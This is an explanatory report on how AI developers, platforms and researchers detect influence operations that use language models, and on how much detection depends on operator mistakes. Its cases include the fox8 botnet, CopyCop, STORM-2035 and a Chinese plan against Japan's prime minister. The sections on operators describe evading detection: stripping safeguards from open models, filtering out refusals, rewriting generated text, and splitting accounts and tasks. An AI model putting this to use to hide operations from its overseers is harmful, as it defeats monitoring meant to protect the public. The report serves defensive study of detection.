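# Detection of AI-assisted influence operations and its dependence on operator mistakes

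## Influence operations and the reports that describe them

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shift opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments run these operations, as do commercial firms that sell them as a service. The practice is far older than language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but in the past few years operators have started using these models to write comments, translate articles and invent the supposed authors. AI developers, social media companies and outside researchers look for this activity and publish some of what they find in what are known as threat reports.

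Most of the operations in these reports reached few people, and some of their operators were careless. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes operators who published ChatGPT's refusals to help them on their own websites and social media accounts. How much did detection depend on such mistakes? And can anyone infer from the known cases how likely defenders would be to catch a campaign that makes few mistakes and can act slowly, or one that an AI system plans and runs for its own ends, with no human operator?

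### Operators, personas and a rule on Facebook

An Iranian case from October 2026, which OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, has most of the usual features of an influence operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used seven fake journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 such articles in roughly a dozen outlets, most of them small or midsize. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write to editors, prepare internal reports and generate social media comments in Persian and English.

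Each of the seven journalists is a persona, an invented identity through which someone else speaks. An operator is a person who runs the accounts, websites or AI tools of an influence operation, and one operator can run many personas. Not everyone who works for an operation is an operator. The same OpenAI report covers a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", that set up a fake research organisation on relations between India and Latin America. It hired people in Latin America who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did their research in good faith and did not know they were working for Russians.

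Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for much the same thing, and prohibits it. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy defines it as a particularly sophisticated form of deception by a network of accounts or pages, in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also required that the network mainly seek to manipulate public debate, but the current one does not. The rule concerns deception about who is speaking, so a network of fake accounts can break it even if everything they post is accurate, while a real person who posts falsehoods under her own name does not break it. The rule also covers only Meta's services. Seven fake journalists who place articles on independent news sites are running an influence operation, but they come under Meta's rule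 only if they also use Facebook, Instagram or another Meta product.

### Detection, attribution, disruption and effect

Headlines about "catching" an influence operation tend to conflate detection, attribution, disruption and effect, which can happen years apart or not at all. Detection means realising that a set of accounts or websites are connected and hide their origin. Attribution means establishing who is responsible. Disruption means hindering the operation, usually by closing accounts. Effect means whatever the operation changed in what people read, believed or did.

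Officials can recognise a hoax years before anyone confirms who ran it. In September 2014, a group of Twitter accounts used videos and a website to spread false news of a chemical accident in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana. Officials soon recognised the hoax, but *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) recounts that the large platforms and the US government took a few more years to confirm that the Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in Saint Petersburg, had run the accounts. Attribution also lagged in the recent cases. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses, and that these updates provided information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

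Attributions also vary in how specific and how firm they are. OpenAI traced Bogus Bylines to Iran, based on the apparent origin of the accounts and the Persian-language prompts, but named no person or organisation. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI cited evidence of connections between Dark Clark and a Russian organisation known as Politology or La Compania, a reported successor to the influence operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, but made no formal attribution.

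The effect of a disruption depends on who carries it out. When OpenAI bans an operator's ChatGPT accounts, the operator loses a writing tool, but the fake personas stay online until someone else removes them. Sometimes the ban is enough to silence them. In June 2024 OpenAI cut off an operation it called "A2Z", which focused mainly on Azerbaijan and its neighbours, and the social media accounts it had identified then stopped posting throughout the European, British and French election periods. Other operations can continue without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against the Japanese prime minister, which it refused to do. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that his colleagues had gone ahead without it. Operators can also persist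 after a platform removes a whole network. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes how the people behind Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian operation the company tracks, responded to years of pressure by splitting one high-volume operation into several smaller campaigns.

Effect is the hardest of the four to establish, and most reports give reach instead. OpenAI often uses the Breakout Scale, which rates in six steps how far an operation spread beyond its own accounts. Reach is also hard to measure. One outlet that ran articles by the fake Iranian journalists had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. That figure is a rough upper bound on one audience, but it doesn't show how many people read the articles or changed their minds because of them. In a Russian-linked case, OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the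 same batch drew almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seems to have mattered more than the text.

### Three places to see an operation from

An influence operation needs internet access and email addresses, then material, then somewhere to publish it. Different companies supply each of these, so they see different parts of the operation. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes the providers of email and internet access as "upstream" and the platforms where finished posts appear, such as X or Facebook, as "downstream". It places AI developers in between, because operators mostly turned to ChatGPT after they had their basic tools and before they had anything to publish.

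An upstream company can see connections and registrations, but usually not their purpose. These details help link separate activities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a hacking case in which someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

The AI developer sees drafts, instructions and sometimes the office work around them, including operators' reports to their superiors, which social media platforms normally can't read. But the developer does not always know where a piece of text ends up, and many requests look innocent. Translating an article or fixing a website's code is ordinary work, and OpenAI calls this the "gray zone", where the same prompt could come from an operator or anyone else. The developer can also observe only the use of its own models. The Chinese police operation used models that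 ran on local machines, where no American company could observe their use.

A platform sees which accounts post, when they post, and how other users respond. It can compare thousands of accounts with one another. It generally cannot see who wrote a comment or what tools they used to write it.

In August 2024, several companies' partial views of one operation happened to fit together. Microsoft published a set of website domains that it attributed to an Iranian operation, STORM-2035. OpenAI used the list to search its own records and found ChatGPT accounts used to write for the websites and for accounts on X and Instagram. It shared this information with other companies. Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at people in Scotland, a link nobody had made publicly before. No company needed to see the whole operation, but each step after the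 first depended on a lead from another company.

Independent researchers can study whatever is public, and OpenAI credits years of their work with helping its own investigations. But as François pointed out in 2019, platforms can see far more than outsiders can, and some platforms' rules prevent researchers from collecting the data they need to look for deceptive networks themselves.

### How a report describes a case

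François, then chief innovation officer at Graphika, a company that studies online networks, also supplied the outline that many reports follow. Her "ABC" divides a deceptive campaign into actor, behaviour and content. The actor is whoever knowingly runs the campaign and conceals it. Behaviour covers the techniques that make a few people look like many, such as automated accounts and paid engagement. Content is the message itself, the only one of the three that every user can see. François observed that the American public had focused on actors, technology companies on behaviour and governments on content. She thought regulators put too much emphasis on content. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* argues for a fourth element, distribution.

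OpenAI kept the actor and behavior categories of the ABC framework but replaced content with "completions", meaning the model's responses to the operator's requests. This suits OpenAI because it has completions in its own records but has to search for published posts, and some completions are never posted. A typical OpenAI case study therefore describes who the users seemed to be, how they worked, what they got the model to produce and, at the end, what impact the operation had.

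The outline has no heading for how the investigators found the operation. Some of the 2024 case studies include a line about this, for example that a tip from a credible source led to the accounts. In others, readers have to infer it from the narrative, if they can.

### Who publishes, and how much

Meta has the longest run of such reports. Its list of disclosures begins in September 2017, and it introduced its policy against coordinated inauthentic behaviour in 2018. It first announced cases as they came up, then published monthly reports from 2020 and quarterly ones from 2022. Meta's newer list shows roughly two reports a year since December 2025. Since 2017 Meta has reported removing more than 200 networks, a figure that includes hackers and harassment campaigns as well as influence operations. By August 2026 the influence operations in its record had come from 81 countries and targeted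 at least 135. Much of this record predates chatbots, so it is a useful baseline for what AI has changed.

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024. It had disrupted five covert influence operations by May 2024 and "more than 20 operations and deceptive networks" by October 2024, and it had reported over 40 networks by October 2025. Four publications in 2026 add at least twelve cases, bringing the total to more than 50. Seven of these appeared in February. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* added two clusters of accounts from China, one of which produced comments blaming AI data centres for families' electricity bills. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" in Israel. Two more cases, Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines, were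 added in October.

These totals include hacking and fraud as well as influence operations. Covert influence operations are the subject of only two of the seven case-study chapters in the October 2025 report, and of nine of the twelve cases from 2026. The totals may also count some operations twice, because one of the two from October 2025, a Russian operation called "Stop News", had already appeared in the October 2024 report. OpenAI has therefore described considerably fewer than 50 distinct influence operations.

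Other publishers appear in the same cases. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, exposed an operation in 2025 that OpenAI then connected to the actor behind A2Z. Microsoft supplied the domains in the STORM-2035 case. Google's threat intelligence analysts gave Meta the lead for another network, which also had links to STORM-2035, according to Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). Because of this overlap, one cannot simply add up the companies' totals, and several apparently separate discoveries go back to a single lead.

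### What the reports leave out

The published cases are a selection, as their publishers acknowledge. Meta publishes its findings "whenever possible" and warns that its reports do not cover everything it enforces against. OpenAI called its 2024 case studies "a sample". Its later total of over 40 networks includes only those it had both disrupted and reported, so the total does not show how many it disrupted without reporting.

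Threat reports also leave out failed investigations. Analysts must sometimes suspect a group of accounts but never establish that anyone coordinates them. The reports also give no rate of false alarms, in which investigators mistake ordinary users for operators. A company could catch every operation on its service by banning everybody, so the number of operations caught is little evidence of a detection method's quality unless one also knows how many innocent people it caught. OpenAI says that it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than single prompts in order to spare everyday users. This is sensible, but outsiders have no figures to check how well it works.

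When OpenAI reports on the misuse of its own product, it has reason to show that it catches abusers and that the product did not help them much. Its findings may still be correct, but outsiders can check only the public posts, not the prompts.

The biggest gap in the reports is how the companies find the operations. When Meta removed a network in Romania, it said it had found the accounts through an "internal investigation" into suspected coordinated inauthentic behaviour in the region, but it did not say what had raised the suspicion. Meta says of its data on hackers' use of its AI models that "what we observe is shaped by where and how we look". The same must be true of influence operations, and the companies mostly don't disclose where or how they look for them.

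They have a decent reason for doing so, since operators also read what is published. After people online had spent months discussing the em dash as a sign of machine-written text, OpenAI found a scam network that was having the dashes removed.

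## What counts as an operator mistake

When OpenAI mentions that an operator published one of ChatGPT's refusals, the refusal may have exposed the operation, or investigators may already have had the accounts and found the refusal while reading through them. It helps to ask whether investigators would have found the operation at about that time without the revealing act, and what the operators would have had to give up to avoid that act.

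The answer to the first question shows whether the act mattered to detection. The answer to the second shows whether a better-run operation would have left the same evidence. An operation can come to light through four kinds of thing:

- An operator mistake is a revealing act that did nothing for the operation and that the operators could have avoided at little cost. Publishing a chatbot's refusal is the standard example.
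- A costly-to-avoid trace is evidence that an operation leaves because avoiding it would cost money, speed or reach. A team that runs 500 accounts from one office could give each its own phone and internet connection, but it would have to pay for 500 of them.
- A necessary trace is evidence that an operation cannot avoid leaving if it is to do its work at all. To change people's minds about a war, operators have to put something about the war in front of them.
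- Outside disclosure is exposure by a leak, a defector, a court case or a confession. It can happen whatever traces the operation left, because an employee can hand over the files of an operation whose accounts were flawless.

Tips from other companies don't need their own category. OpenAI began investigating "No Bell", a probably Russian operation that placed articles in African news outlets, after a tip from Meta. The tip was OpenAI's detection route, meaning the first event that led its investigators to the operation. But something must have drawn Meta's attention first, and that could have been a mistake or any of the other three categories.

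### The fox8 botnet

The clearest example of a mistake comes from a botnet, a network of automated accounts under common control, that operated on Twitter in 2023. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, named it "fox8" after one of the websites it promoted. The accounts mostly posted about cryptocurrency, so fox8 was closer to a commercial scam than a political campaign, but its operator still had to make many fake accounts look like real people.

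When ChatGPT refused a request in early 2023, it often used the phrase "as an AI language model". A program that posts whatever ChatGPT returns will post these refusals too. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase between October 2022 and April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 were probably humans simply sharing ChatGPT's output.

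During this check, Yang and Menczer noticed that some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three supposed news sites. All three domains dated from 8 or 9 February 2023 and led to the same server. The sites took their articles from real outlets such as Forbes and used pop-ups to urge visitors to install suspicious software. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of the three sites, and Yang and Menczer call these accounts fox8.

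A sample of up to 200 recent tweets from each account contained 1,205 that revealed the use of ChatGPT. About 81% of these were refusals to write something harmful. Another 12% explained that ChatGPT could not do what the operator had asked, such as browse Twitter. Many of these explanations appeared in replies to other users, which suggests that the operator was using ChatGPT to hold automated conversations.

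The researchers had at most 200 tweets from each of 1,140 accounts, or 228,000 in total, so at least 0.5% of the tweets were slips that exposed the bot. The accounts had posted only about 150 tweets each on average, or roughly 170,000 in total, which raises the minimum to about 0.7%, or one tweet in 140.

That rate applies only to accounts that slipped. The search could find only bots that had posted the phrase, so all 1,140 had done so at least once. These accounts averaged barely more than one slip each, so the operator probably had other bots that never slipped. If so, the botnet was larger than 1,140 accounts, and its overall slip rate may have been lower.

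Could anyone have found fox8 without the slips? Yang and Menczer tried three automated tools on it:

- Botometer, which their own research group had helped to develop, uses more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, posts and contacts to estimate whether it is a bot. It recognised almost none of the fox8 accounts. The version they used predated ChatGPT.
- GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, gave probabilities near zero even to the tweets in which ChatGPT identified itself.
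- OpenAI's text classifier gave high scores to those tweets, but its scores for the bots' other tweets were all over the range.

The third tool looked promising, so Yang and Menczer tested it further. They averaged its scores for each account and looked for the threshold that best separated the 1,140 bots from 1,140 accounts known to be human. The best threshold, 52.7, gave an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean catching every bot and flagging no humans. They then applied this threshold to 1,986 randomly chosen accounts active in May 2023, and it flagged 815 (41%). The researchers inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked at all suspicious. Many of the wrongly flagged accounts had posted only one or two very short tweets. "Thank you" and "amen," for example, each scored above 60.

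The laboratory result was misleading partly because half the accounts in that test were bots. On Twitter, where the researchers believed such bots were still rare, misclassifying even a modest share of humans as bots would produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

Without the slips, Yang and Menczer would probably not have found fox8. They also found coordination signals, which are similarities between accounts' behaviour that are unlikely to arise by chance. For example, the bots followed one another in an unusually dense and even pattern. But the researchers found these signals after using the slips to identify which accounts to compare. Twitter's own staff, who could compare any accounts, might not have needed the slips.

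The fox8 operator could have had the program discard any post containing "AI language model", which would have taken a line or two of code. Yang and Menczer expected later operators to do this, and called fox8 the likely tip of an iceberg because others "may not be as careless". Menczer made the same point in an article republished by Stuff (2026), calling the coders "a bit sloppy". He added that better coders could also use open-source models altered to remove their safeguards. It is a reasonable guess that many other operations go undetected, but a search for slips can't measure how many operators avoid them.

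If the botnet existed to promote the three websites, as seems to be the case, its accounts had to link to them. Using only three sites for more than a thousand accounts saved effort, and making the accounts' links less alike would have required more sites. The closely spaced registration dates, however, were a mistake, since the operator could have spread them over a few weeks with no extra effort.

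### Refusals on Telegram

Other operators made the same mistake as fox8's, but it is less clear that the mistake led to their discovery. OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024) describes a Russian network that used at least a dozen Telegram accounts to post political comments in Russian and English. For the English comments, the operators had ChatGPT write as invented Americans of different backgrounds and political views. ChatGPT sometimes declined, and the network posted the refusal. In one refusal that Quartz quotes, ChatGPT offers to help but says it cannot immerse itself in the role of a 57-year-old.

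OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) lists this mistake and two others. An Iranian operation's website displayed messages from ChatGPT among its topic tags, apparently because the operators had automated the tagging. The Russian operation Doppelganger posted a comment about Ukraine on a video about Gaza. OpenAI concluded that AI can change operators' tools but "does not change the operators themselves", who were as prone to error as earlier generations.

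That is a fair description of the people, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI caught them. OpenAI has not said what led it to Bad Grammar. It had records of the operators' requests, including requests for help with code apparently meant to automate posting on Telegram, and it could match ChatGPT's answers to public comments, so it might well have found the network even if no refusal had appeared on Telegram. Posting the refusals was certainly a mistake, but it is unknown whether it contributed to detection.

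The words "at little cost" are also a problem, because avoiding any one slip costs little but avoiding all of them is expensive, especially for an operation that pays for volume. In "Trolling Stone", a network that defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, OpenAI found instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day. At fox8's minimum slip rate of 0.5%, such an account would make a slip about once every ten days. A filter would stop the refusals, but not the wrong caption or the stray instruction. Catching those requires someone to read every post before it goes out, which takes time and wages. An operator who expects to lose little from exposure may reasonably skip this review.

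It therefore makes sense to apply the definition to single acts. Omitting a filter is a mistake even if the operation could never have been careful about everything.

### A slip that somebody invented

Some apparent operator mistakes are fake. On 18 June 2024, during an argument on X, an account posted what looked like an error message. It contained an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration in English, and it indicated that the user had run out of credit for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Readers thought the account belonged to a Russian troll who had let the credit run out.

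OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) reports that the message could not have come from OpenAI's models, because it contained invalid code and the wrong model name. Someone, probably in the United States, seems to have written it by hand. The same person had earlier used ChatGPT to write argumentative replies to strangers on subjects ranging from motorcycles to whether the Earth is flat.

One screenshot showed the original post with five reposts and three likes, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, and journalists began contacting OpenAI. No other deceptive activity among the case studies in OpenAI's October 2024 report got as much social media reach or press interest. OpenAI thought the hoax appealed to people partly because they already believed Russian trolls could be laughably inept.

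Anyone can fake a refusal or an error message, so a screenshot of one is weak evidence that an operation exists. OpenAI could check this one against its own records, but outsiders could judge it only by the faulty code. The evidence for Fox8 is much stronger because the accounts shared the websites and the pattern of followers as well as the phrase. The hoax is also a reason to distrust any impression from social media that operators are incompetent, since people share funny mistakes whether or not they are real.

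### What operators fix after exposure

What operators do after someone publishes a trace can show how hard it is to avoid. CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, offers several examples. The network used language models to rewrite real news articles with a political slant. Its operators left traces of their instructions in the articles, so the security company Recorded Future (2024) could tell roughly what they had asked for. On one site, according to The Next Web (2024), more than 90 articles contained the same request for a conservative rewrite hostile to the French government.

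Recorded Future published its findings on 9 May 2024. Over the next three days the operators registered nearly all of 120 new domains. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) describes what had changed by late June:

- The articles contained fewer traces of AI use. The operators had managed this within weeks while adding well over a hundred sites, so it can't have been very expensive. The leftover instructions were a mistake.
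- The new sites no longer used the network's visitor-tracking software, which had helped Recorded Future to link the old ones. The operators thereby lost their detailed traffic figures. This was a costly-to-avoid trace, and they paid to remove it.
- The images still had file names that contained the headline of the plagiarised article, although Recorded Future had pointed this out in May. It used the reused names, along with registration patterns, to find the new sites. Renaming the files automatically would have cost almost nothing.

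Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) found evidence that the operators had later switched to running their own copies of Llama 3, a freely available model from Meta, with the safeguards removed. Such a model is much less likely to refuse requests, and no AI developer can read the prompts. Even so, Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* found telltale machine phrases in the articles.

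The operators also kept registering domains in batches and putting them on linked servers. On a single day in January 2025, they registered 35 websites aimed at Americans and almost certainly hosted them all on one server. Registering and hosting each site separately would have been slow and expensive for a network that set up at least 300 sites that year, so this looks like a trace that was costly to avoid.

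CopyCop's operators gave up useful traffic data and went to the trouble of hosting their own models, but they didn't change the file names, which would have been easier. Perhaps they never read that part of the May report, or perhaps they didn't mind if analysts found the sites as long as the articles still had readers. Either way, an operation can make elementary mistakes and still have the money and patience for difficult precautions.

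### Office hours, languages and scripts

Habits are the hardest acts to classify. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on "Silver Lining Playbook", a small set of ChatGPT accounts used to draft emails to US state officials and policy analysts. The emails offered paid work and purported to come from a Hong Kong consultancy called Nimbus Hub Consulting. This looked more like an attempt to recruit sources than to sway opinion, but the users had to maintain a false identity, as people running influence operations do.

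OpenAI thought the users were really in mainland China. They were mostly active during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, which conceal a user's location. They also wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese characters, which are typical of the mainland, rather than the Traditional characters typical of Hong Kong. OpenAI presents these clues as evidence of where the users were and does not say what first led it to the accounts. The clues can still be sorted by how hard they would have been to avoid.

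Working hours are hard to hide when people do the work. An employer who wants staff in Beijing to keep New York hours has to find people willing to work nights, and supervisors to work with them. A program, however, can publish at any time, so it is a mistake if a network's scheduled posts all stop when offices close in Moscow. Working hours were also a weak clue in this case, because Hong Kong and Beijing share a time zone and the users' hours fit their cover story.

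The language of the prompts is also hard to change. People work faster and more precisely in their own language, so an operation that forbade it would have to accept worse instructions or hire different staff. Machine translation has made switching easier and will presumably continue to do so, so prompting in one's own language could reasonably count as a mistake in a few years. The recipients of the emails saw only English, and the prompts were revealing only because OpenAI could read them.

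The choice of script was a small mistake. Ordinary software converts Simplified characters into Traditional ones, and OpenAI has described a phishing group that used ChatGPT to produce text in both. Conversion would not have made the disguise perfect, since vocabulary also differs between Hong Kong and the mainland. But the only benefit of writing in Simplified characters was not having to change their keyboard settings. The users probably didn't think their prompts had to match their cover story.

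One group of Russian operators promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed Israeli "expert community" that OpenAI exposed in August 2026. They prompted ChatGPT in Russian but told it to hide any sign of this in the social media posts it wrote for them. But the institute's website, whose articles did not come from ChatGPT, referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and Germans call an alliance of their red, yellow and green parties a traffic-light coalition. Someone had apparently run a Slavic text through a translation program without checking the result. This counts as a mistake because anyone who followed German politics could have corrected it in seconds.

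The website had a larger weakness that was harder to fix. OpenAI sampled 36 articles linked to the institute's claimed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. The false credits were careless, but the copying saved the operators from commissioning dozens of academic papers.

OpenAI's investigation started with AI-generated social media posts and reached the website from there, so neither the phrase nor the copying seems to have led OpenAI to the operation. The operators could have written those posts without ChatGPT, but they probably had to post something to promote the institute.

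## How AI developers find operations in their own records

OpenAI could uncover the whole International Burke Institute from a few promotional posts because it had a record of the requests behind them. Investigators of older influence operations mostly had to work from what the operators published. An AI developer can also read what the operators asked for, including things they never meant outsiders to see.

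### What a developer can see

The main evidence is the prompts (the instructions users type) and the model's answers. A prompt often reveals more than the finished text. No Bell, the Russian operation that placed articles in African news outlets, was named after an article proposing the president of Angola for the Nobel Peace Prize. Readers saw an odd opinion piece, but OpenAI could see from the prompts that the user wanted to antagonise Donald Trump's team and had pasted in edits and feedback in Russian from a manager.

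Users upload files as well. The operators who blamed AI data centres for electricity bills gave ChatGPT a report that set out their objectives and explained how to create social media accounts that platforms would not detect.

The developer also has account and connection data, such as an account's email address, network and active hours. None of this proves much alone, since many ordinary people use VPNs or work at night, but it can link accounts to each other. In 2024 a hacking group known as SweetSpecter sent OpenAI's staff emails with malicious attachments. OpenAI examined the infrastructure behind the emails and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using it to research software vulnerabilities. An investigator could find accounts this way even if every prompt looked innocent.

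The volume and variety of requests can show whether a person or a program is making them. A2Z, the operation that praised Azerbaijan, used OpenAI's API, which lets software send requests to a model automatically. It had the model write biographies for its personas, analyse other people's posts, draft replies and proofread them. OpenAI found about 150 matching accounts on X and Facebook. Using the model saved the operators the cost of a large team, but it also meant that OpenAI could see nearly every stage of their work and cut it off.

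OpenAI often cannot tell whether anyone sent an email that ChatGPT drafted, and it cannot read private messages on X. It also may not deal with the operator directly. For example, "Bet Bot", a network that sent people links to gambling sites, reached OpenAI's models through an Israeli startup.

### From a lead to a group of banned accounts

OpenAI's case studies show roughly how an investigation runs. It starts with a lead, which may be outside information, such as Microsoft's list of STORM-2035 websites, or something unusual in the developer's own records. Investigators look for accounts that fit the lead, such as those used to write articles that later appeared on one of the websites. They then look for other accounts that share connections, habits or text with these.

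Investigators then have to read through these accounts' activity, often in several languages. In the SweetSpecter case, OpenAI's staff used ChatGPT to sort, translate and summarise the accounts' conversations. OpenAI says its AI tools have cut some steps of its investigations from days to minutes, though people still make the judgements. Investigators also search the public internet for the generated text to find where the operation publishes, which may reveal accounts or websites missing from the original lead. Finally, OpenAI bans the accounts and passes information to other companies.

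Operators often try to continue after a ban. Those behind "High Five", a campaign supporting the Philippine president, apparently tried several times to return. A Rwandan network opened new accounts and kept producing similar election posts until OpenAI banned those accounts too.

In *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), OpenAI announced that it had removed ChatGPT accounts that STORM-2035 used to write for both its websites and its social media personas. By June 2025, when OpenAI reported their return, the operators had become more cautious and seemed to be keeping different kinds of work apart. They used the new accounts only to write short comments, usually a dozen at a time, and posted them only on X, which would make it harder to trace the comments to any websites. But one persona that usually wrote in English about Scotland suddenly posted in Spanish about Gaza,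 probably because somebody had used the wrong account.

Stop News, a Russian operation that OpenAI first investigated after reading a threat report by Meta, changed less. The operators returned in 2025 and wrote for websites posing as the same African and British news outlets as before. They made far fewer images, a change that VIGINUM, a French agency that tracks foreign interference online, dated to the publication of Meta's and OpenAI's reports. The images were easy to give up, but dropping the outlets' names would have meant starting again with no audience, so the names look like a trace that is hard for the operators to avoid.

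### Matching generated text to public posts

The simplest method is to match a model's output word for word with public posts. In "Fish Food", a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media brand, asked for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Someone without access to the prompt would have seen six people with similar opinions. OpenAI could tell from the prompt that the tweets had a common source, but could not work out how they got from the ChatGPT user to the six accounts.

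Matching a developer's records to public posts can also show how much of a discussion is fake. "Sneer Review", a Chinese operation, promoted a TikTok video that falsely accused a Pakistani activist of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI counted 220 comments that the operators had generated for the video, and TikTok displayed 199 under it, so most of the apparent public reaction had probably come from ChatGPT.

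Small edits do not prevent a match. Someone removed the dashes from a No Bell article before a Ghanaian website published it, which garbled a sentence, but OpenAI still recognised the text. More thorough rewriting makes text harder to match. In February 2025 OpenAI described an Iranian operator who seemed to rephrase articles after generating them. OpenAI used its models to compare the meaning of the two versions, rather than their exact words, and concluded that the published one was very likely a rewrite. A match in meaning is weaker evidence than identical text, since two writers covering the same event from the same political angle will also produce similar articles. OpenAI has not said how often its comparison mistakes such articles for rewrites.

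Investigators can also match text to video. When Stop News returned, its operators had ChatGPT write a script in Russian, split it into two-sentence pieces, and turn each piece into a prompt for another company's video generator. OpenAI found a TikTok video whose images matched those prompts. One French caption contained a grammatical error, "ces" for "ses", that was not in ChatGPT's translation. Someone had presumably transcribed the caption from the soundtrack without having a French speaker check it.

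This method is less reliable for very short comments. High Five's comments were typically no more than ten words long, and real people could easily have written some of the same sentences. A single match is therefore weak evidence, but coincidence is a much less likely explanation when dozens of comments from one batch match ones posted under the same few videos.

Developers sometimes find no published copy of the text an operation generated. OpenAI could not find the comments about dissidents written by "Peer Review", a Chinese group promoting a tool to monitor protests abroad. It also never found an article in which a STORM-2035 user wanted to argue that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved Iran superior to Russia and China. The operators may not have published these texts, or may have published them where OpenAI could not see them.

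### What OpenAI says led it to each operation

The table below covers 24 cases in seven reports, from October 2024 to August 2026. It leaves out Bet Bot and the invented error message on X, which OpenAI listed under influence operations although neither was one.

| Report | Operation | Apparent origin and subject | Detection route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oct 2024 | Stop News | Russia; Africa and Ukraine | Published report by Meta |
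| | A2Z | United States; praise of Azerbaijan | Internal investigation |
| | STORM-2035 | Iran; US election, Scotland, Gaza | Published report by Microsoft |
| | Rwandan election network | Rwanda; praise of the ruling party | Published research by Clemson University |
| | Corrupt Comment | Unknown; attacks on Alexei Navalny's foundation | Internal investigation |
| | Tort Report | Unknown; complaints against independent Vietnamese media | Internal investigation |
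| Feb 2025 | Sponsored Discontent | China; anti-American articles in Latin America | Not stated |
| | Iranian cluster | Iran; material for two known operations | Not stated |
| | Ghanaian election network | Unknown; support for one candidate | Not stated in the overview |
| June 2025 | Sneer Review | China; Taiwan, Pakistan, US aid | Bulk generation of posts |
| | High Five | Philippines; praise of the president | Not stated |
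| | VAGue Focus | China; fake journalists and consultants | Not stated |
| | Helgoland Bite | Russia; German election | Not stated |
| | Uncle Spam | China; both sides of US disputes | Tip from Meta |
| | STORM-2035 | Iran; US immigration, Scotland, Ireland | Known actor returning |
| Oct 2025 | Stop News | Russia; Africa and Ukraine | Known actor returning |
| | Nine—emdash Line | China; South China Sea, Hong Kong | Not stated |
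| Feb 2026 | Trolling Stone | Several countries; defence of an alleged cult leader | Not stated |
| | No Bell | Russia; African politics | Tip from Meta |
| | Fish Food | Russia; posts for Rybar and other accounts | Not stated |
| | Cyber special operations | China; dissidents and a Japanese politician | Not stated |
| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon | China; US electricity prices | Not stated |
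| | Tech and Tariffs | China; US technology policy | Not stated |
| Aug 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia; a fake expert community | Internal investigation |

"Not stated" is the largest group, with 12 of the 24 cases. In another four, OpenAI says that it investigated but not what prompted it to. In these 16 cases, two thirds of the total, nobody outside the company can tell what first alerted it.

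OpenAI does not attribute any of these discoveries to a slip, but slips could still have played a part. A slip could have led to the discovery in any of the 16 unexplained cases. The same is true of the five that began with somebody else's work, since OpenAI does not explain, for example, how Meta came across Uncle Spam. OpenAI also does not say what gave away the two returning operations, though it already knew their habits and could watch for them.

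Sneer Review is the only case in which OpenAI attributes detection to something in its own records. The company noticed accounts producing social media posts in bulk that looked like the work of an influence operation. This trace was hard to avoid because the operators wanted hundreds of comments. To get them without a visible burst of requests, they would have had to work more slowly, spread the work over more accounts or use another model.

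So anywhere from zero to 23 of these 24 discoveries could have begun with an operator mistake. The published record neither supports nor refutes the claim that mistakes explain most detection by AI developers.

The reports also became less informative over time about how developers found the operations. In October 2024, OpenAI gave at least a brief explanation for every case, but most of the later case studies have none.

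### China's "cyber special operations"

The most detailed view of an influence operation in these reports comes from one of the cases where the developer did not say how it found the operation. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics.

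In mid-October 2025 the user asked for something more ambitious. The Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister, had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The user wanted help with a plan to discredit her. It had six parts:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about her
- attacking her position on immigration, including through complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents
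- stirring up anger about the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right sympathies
- directing anger towards American tariffs and away from China
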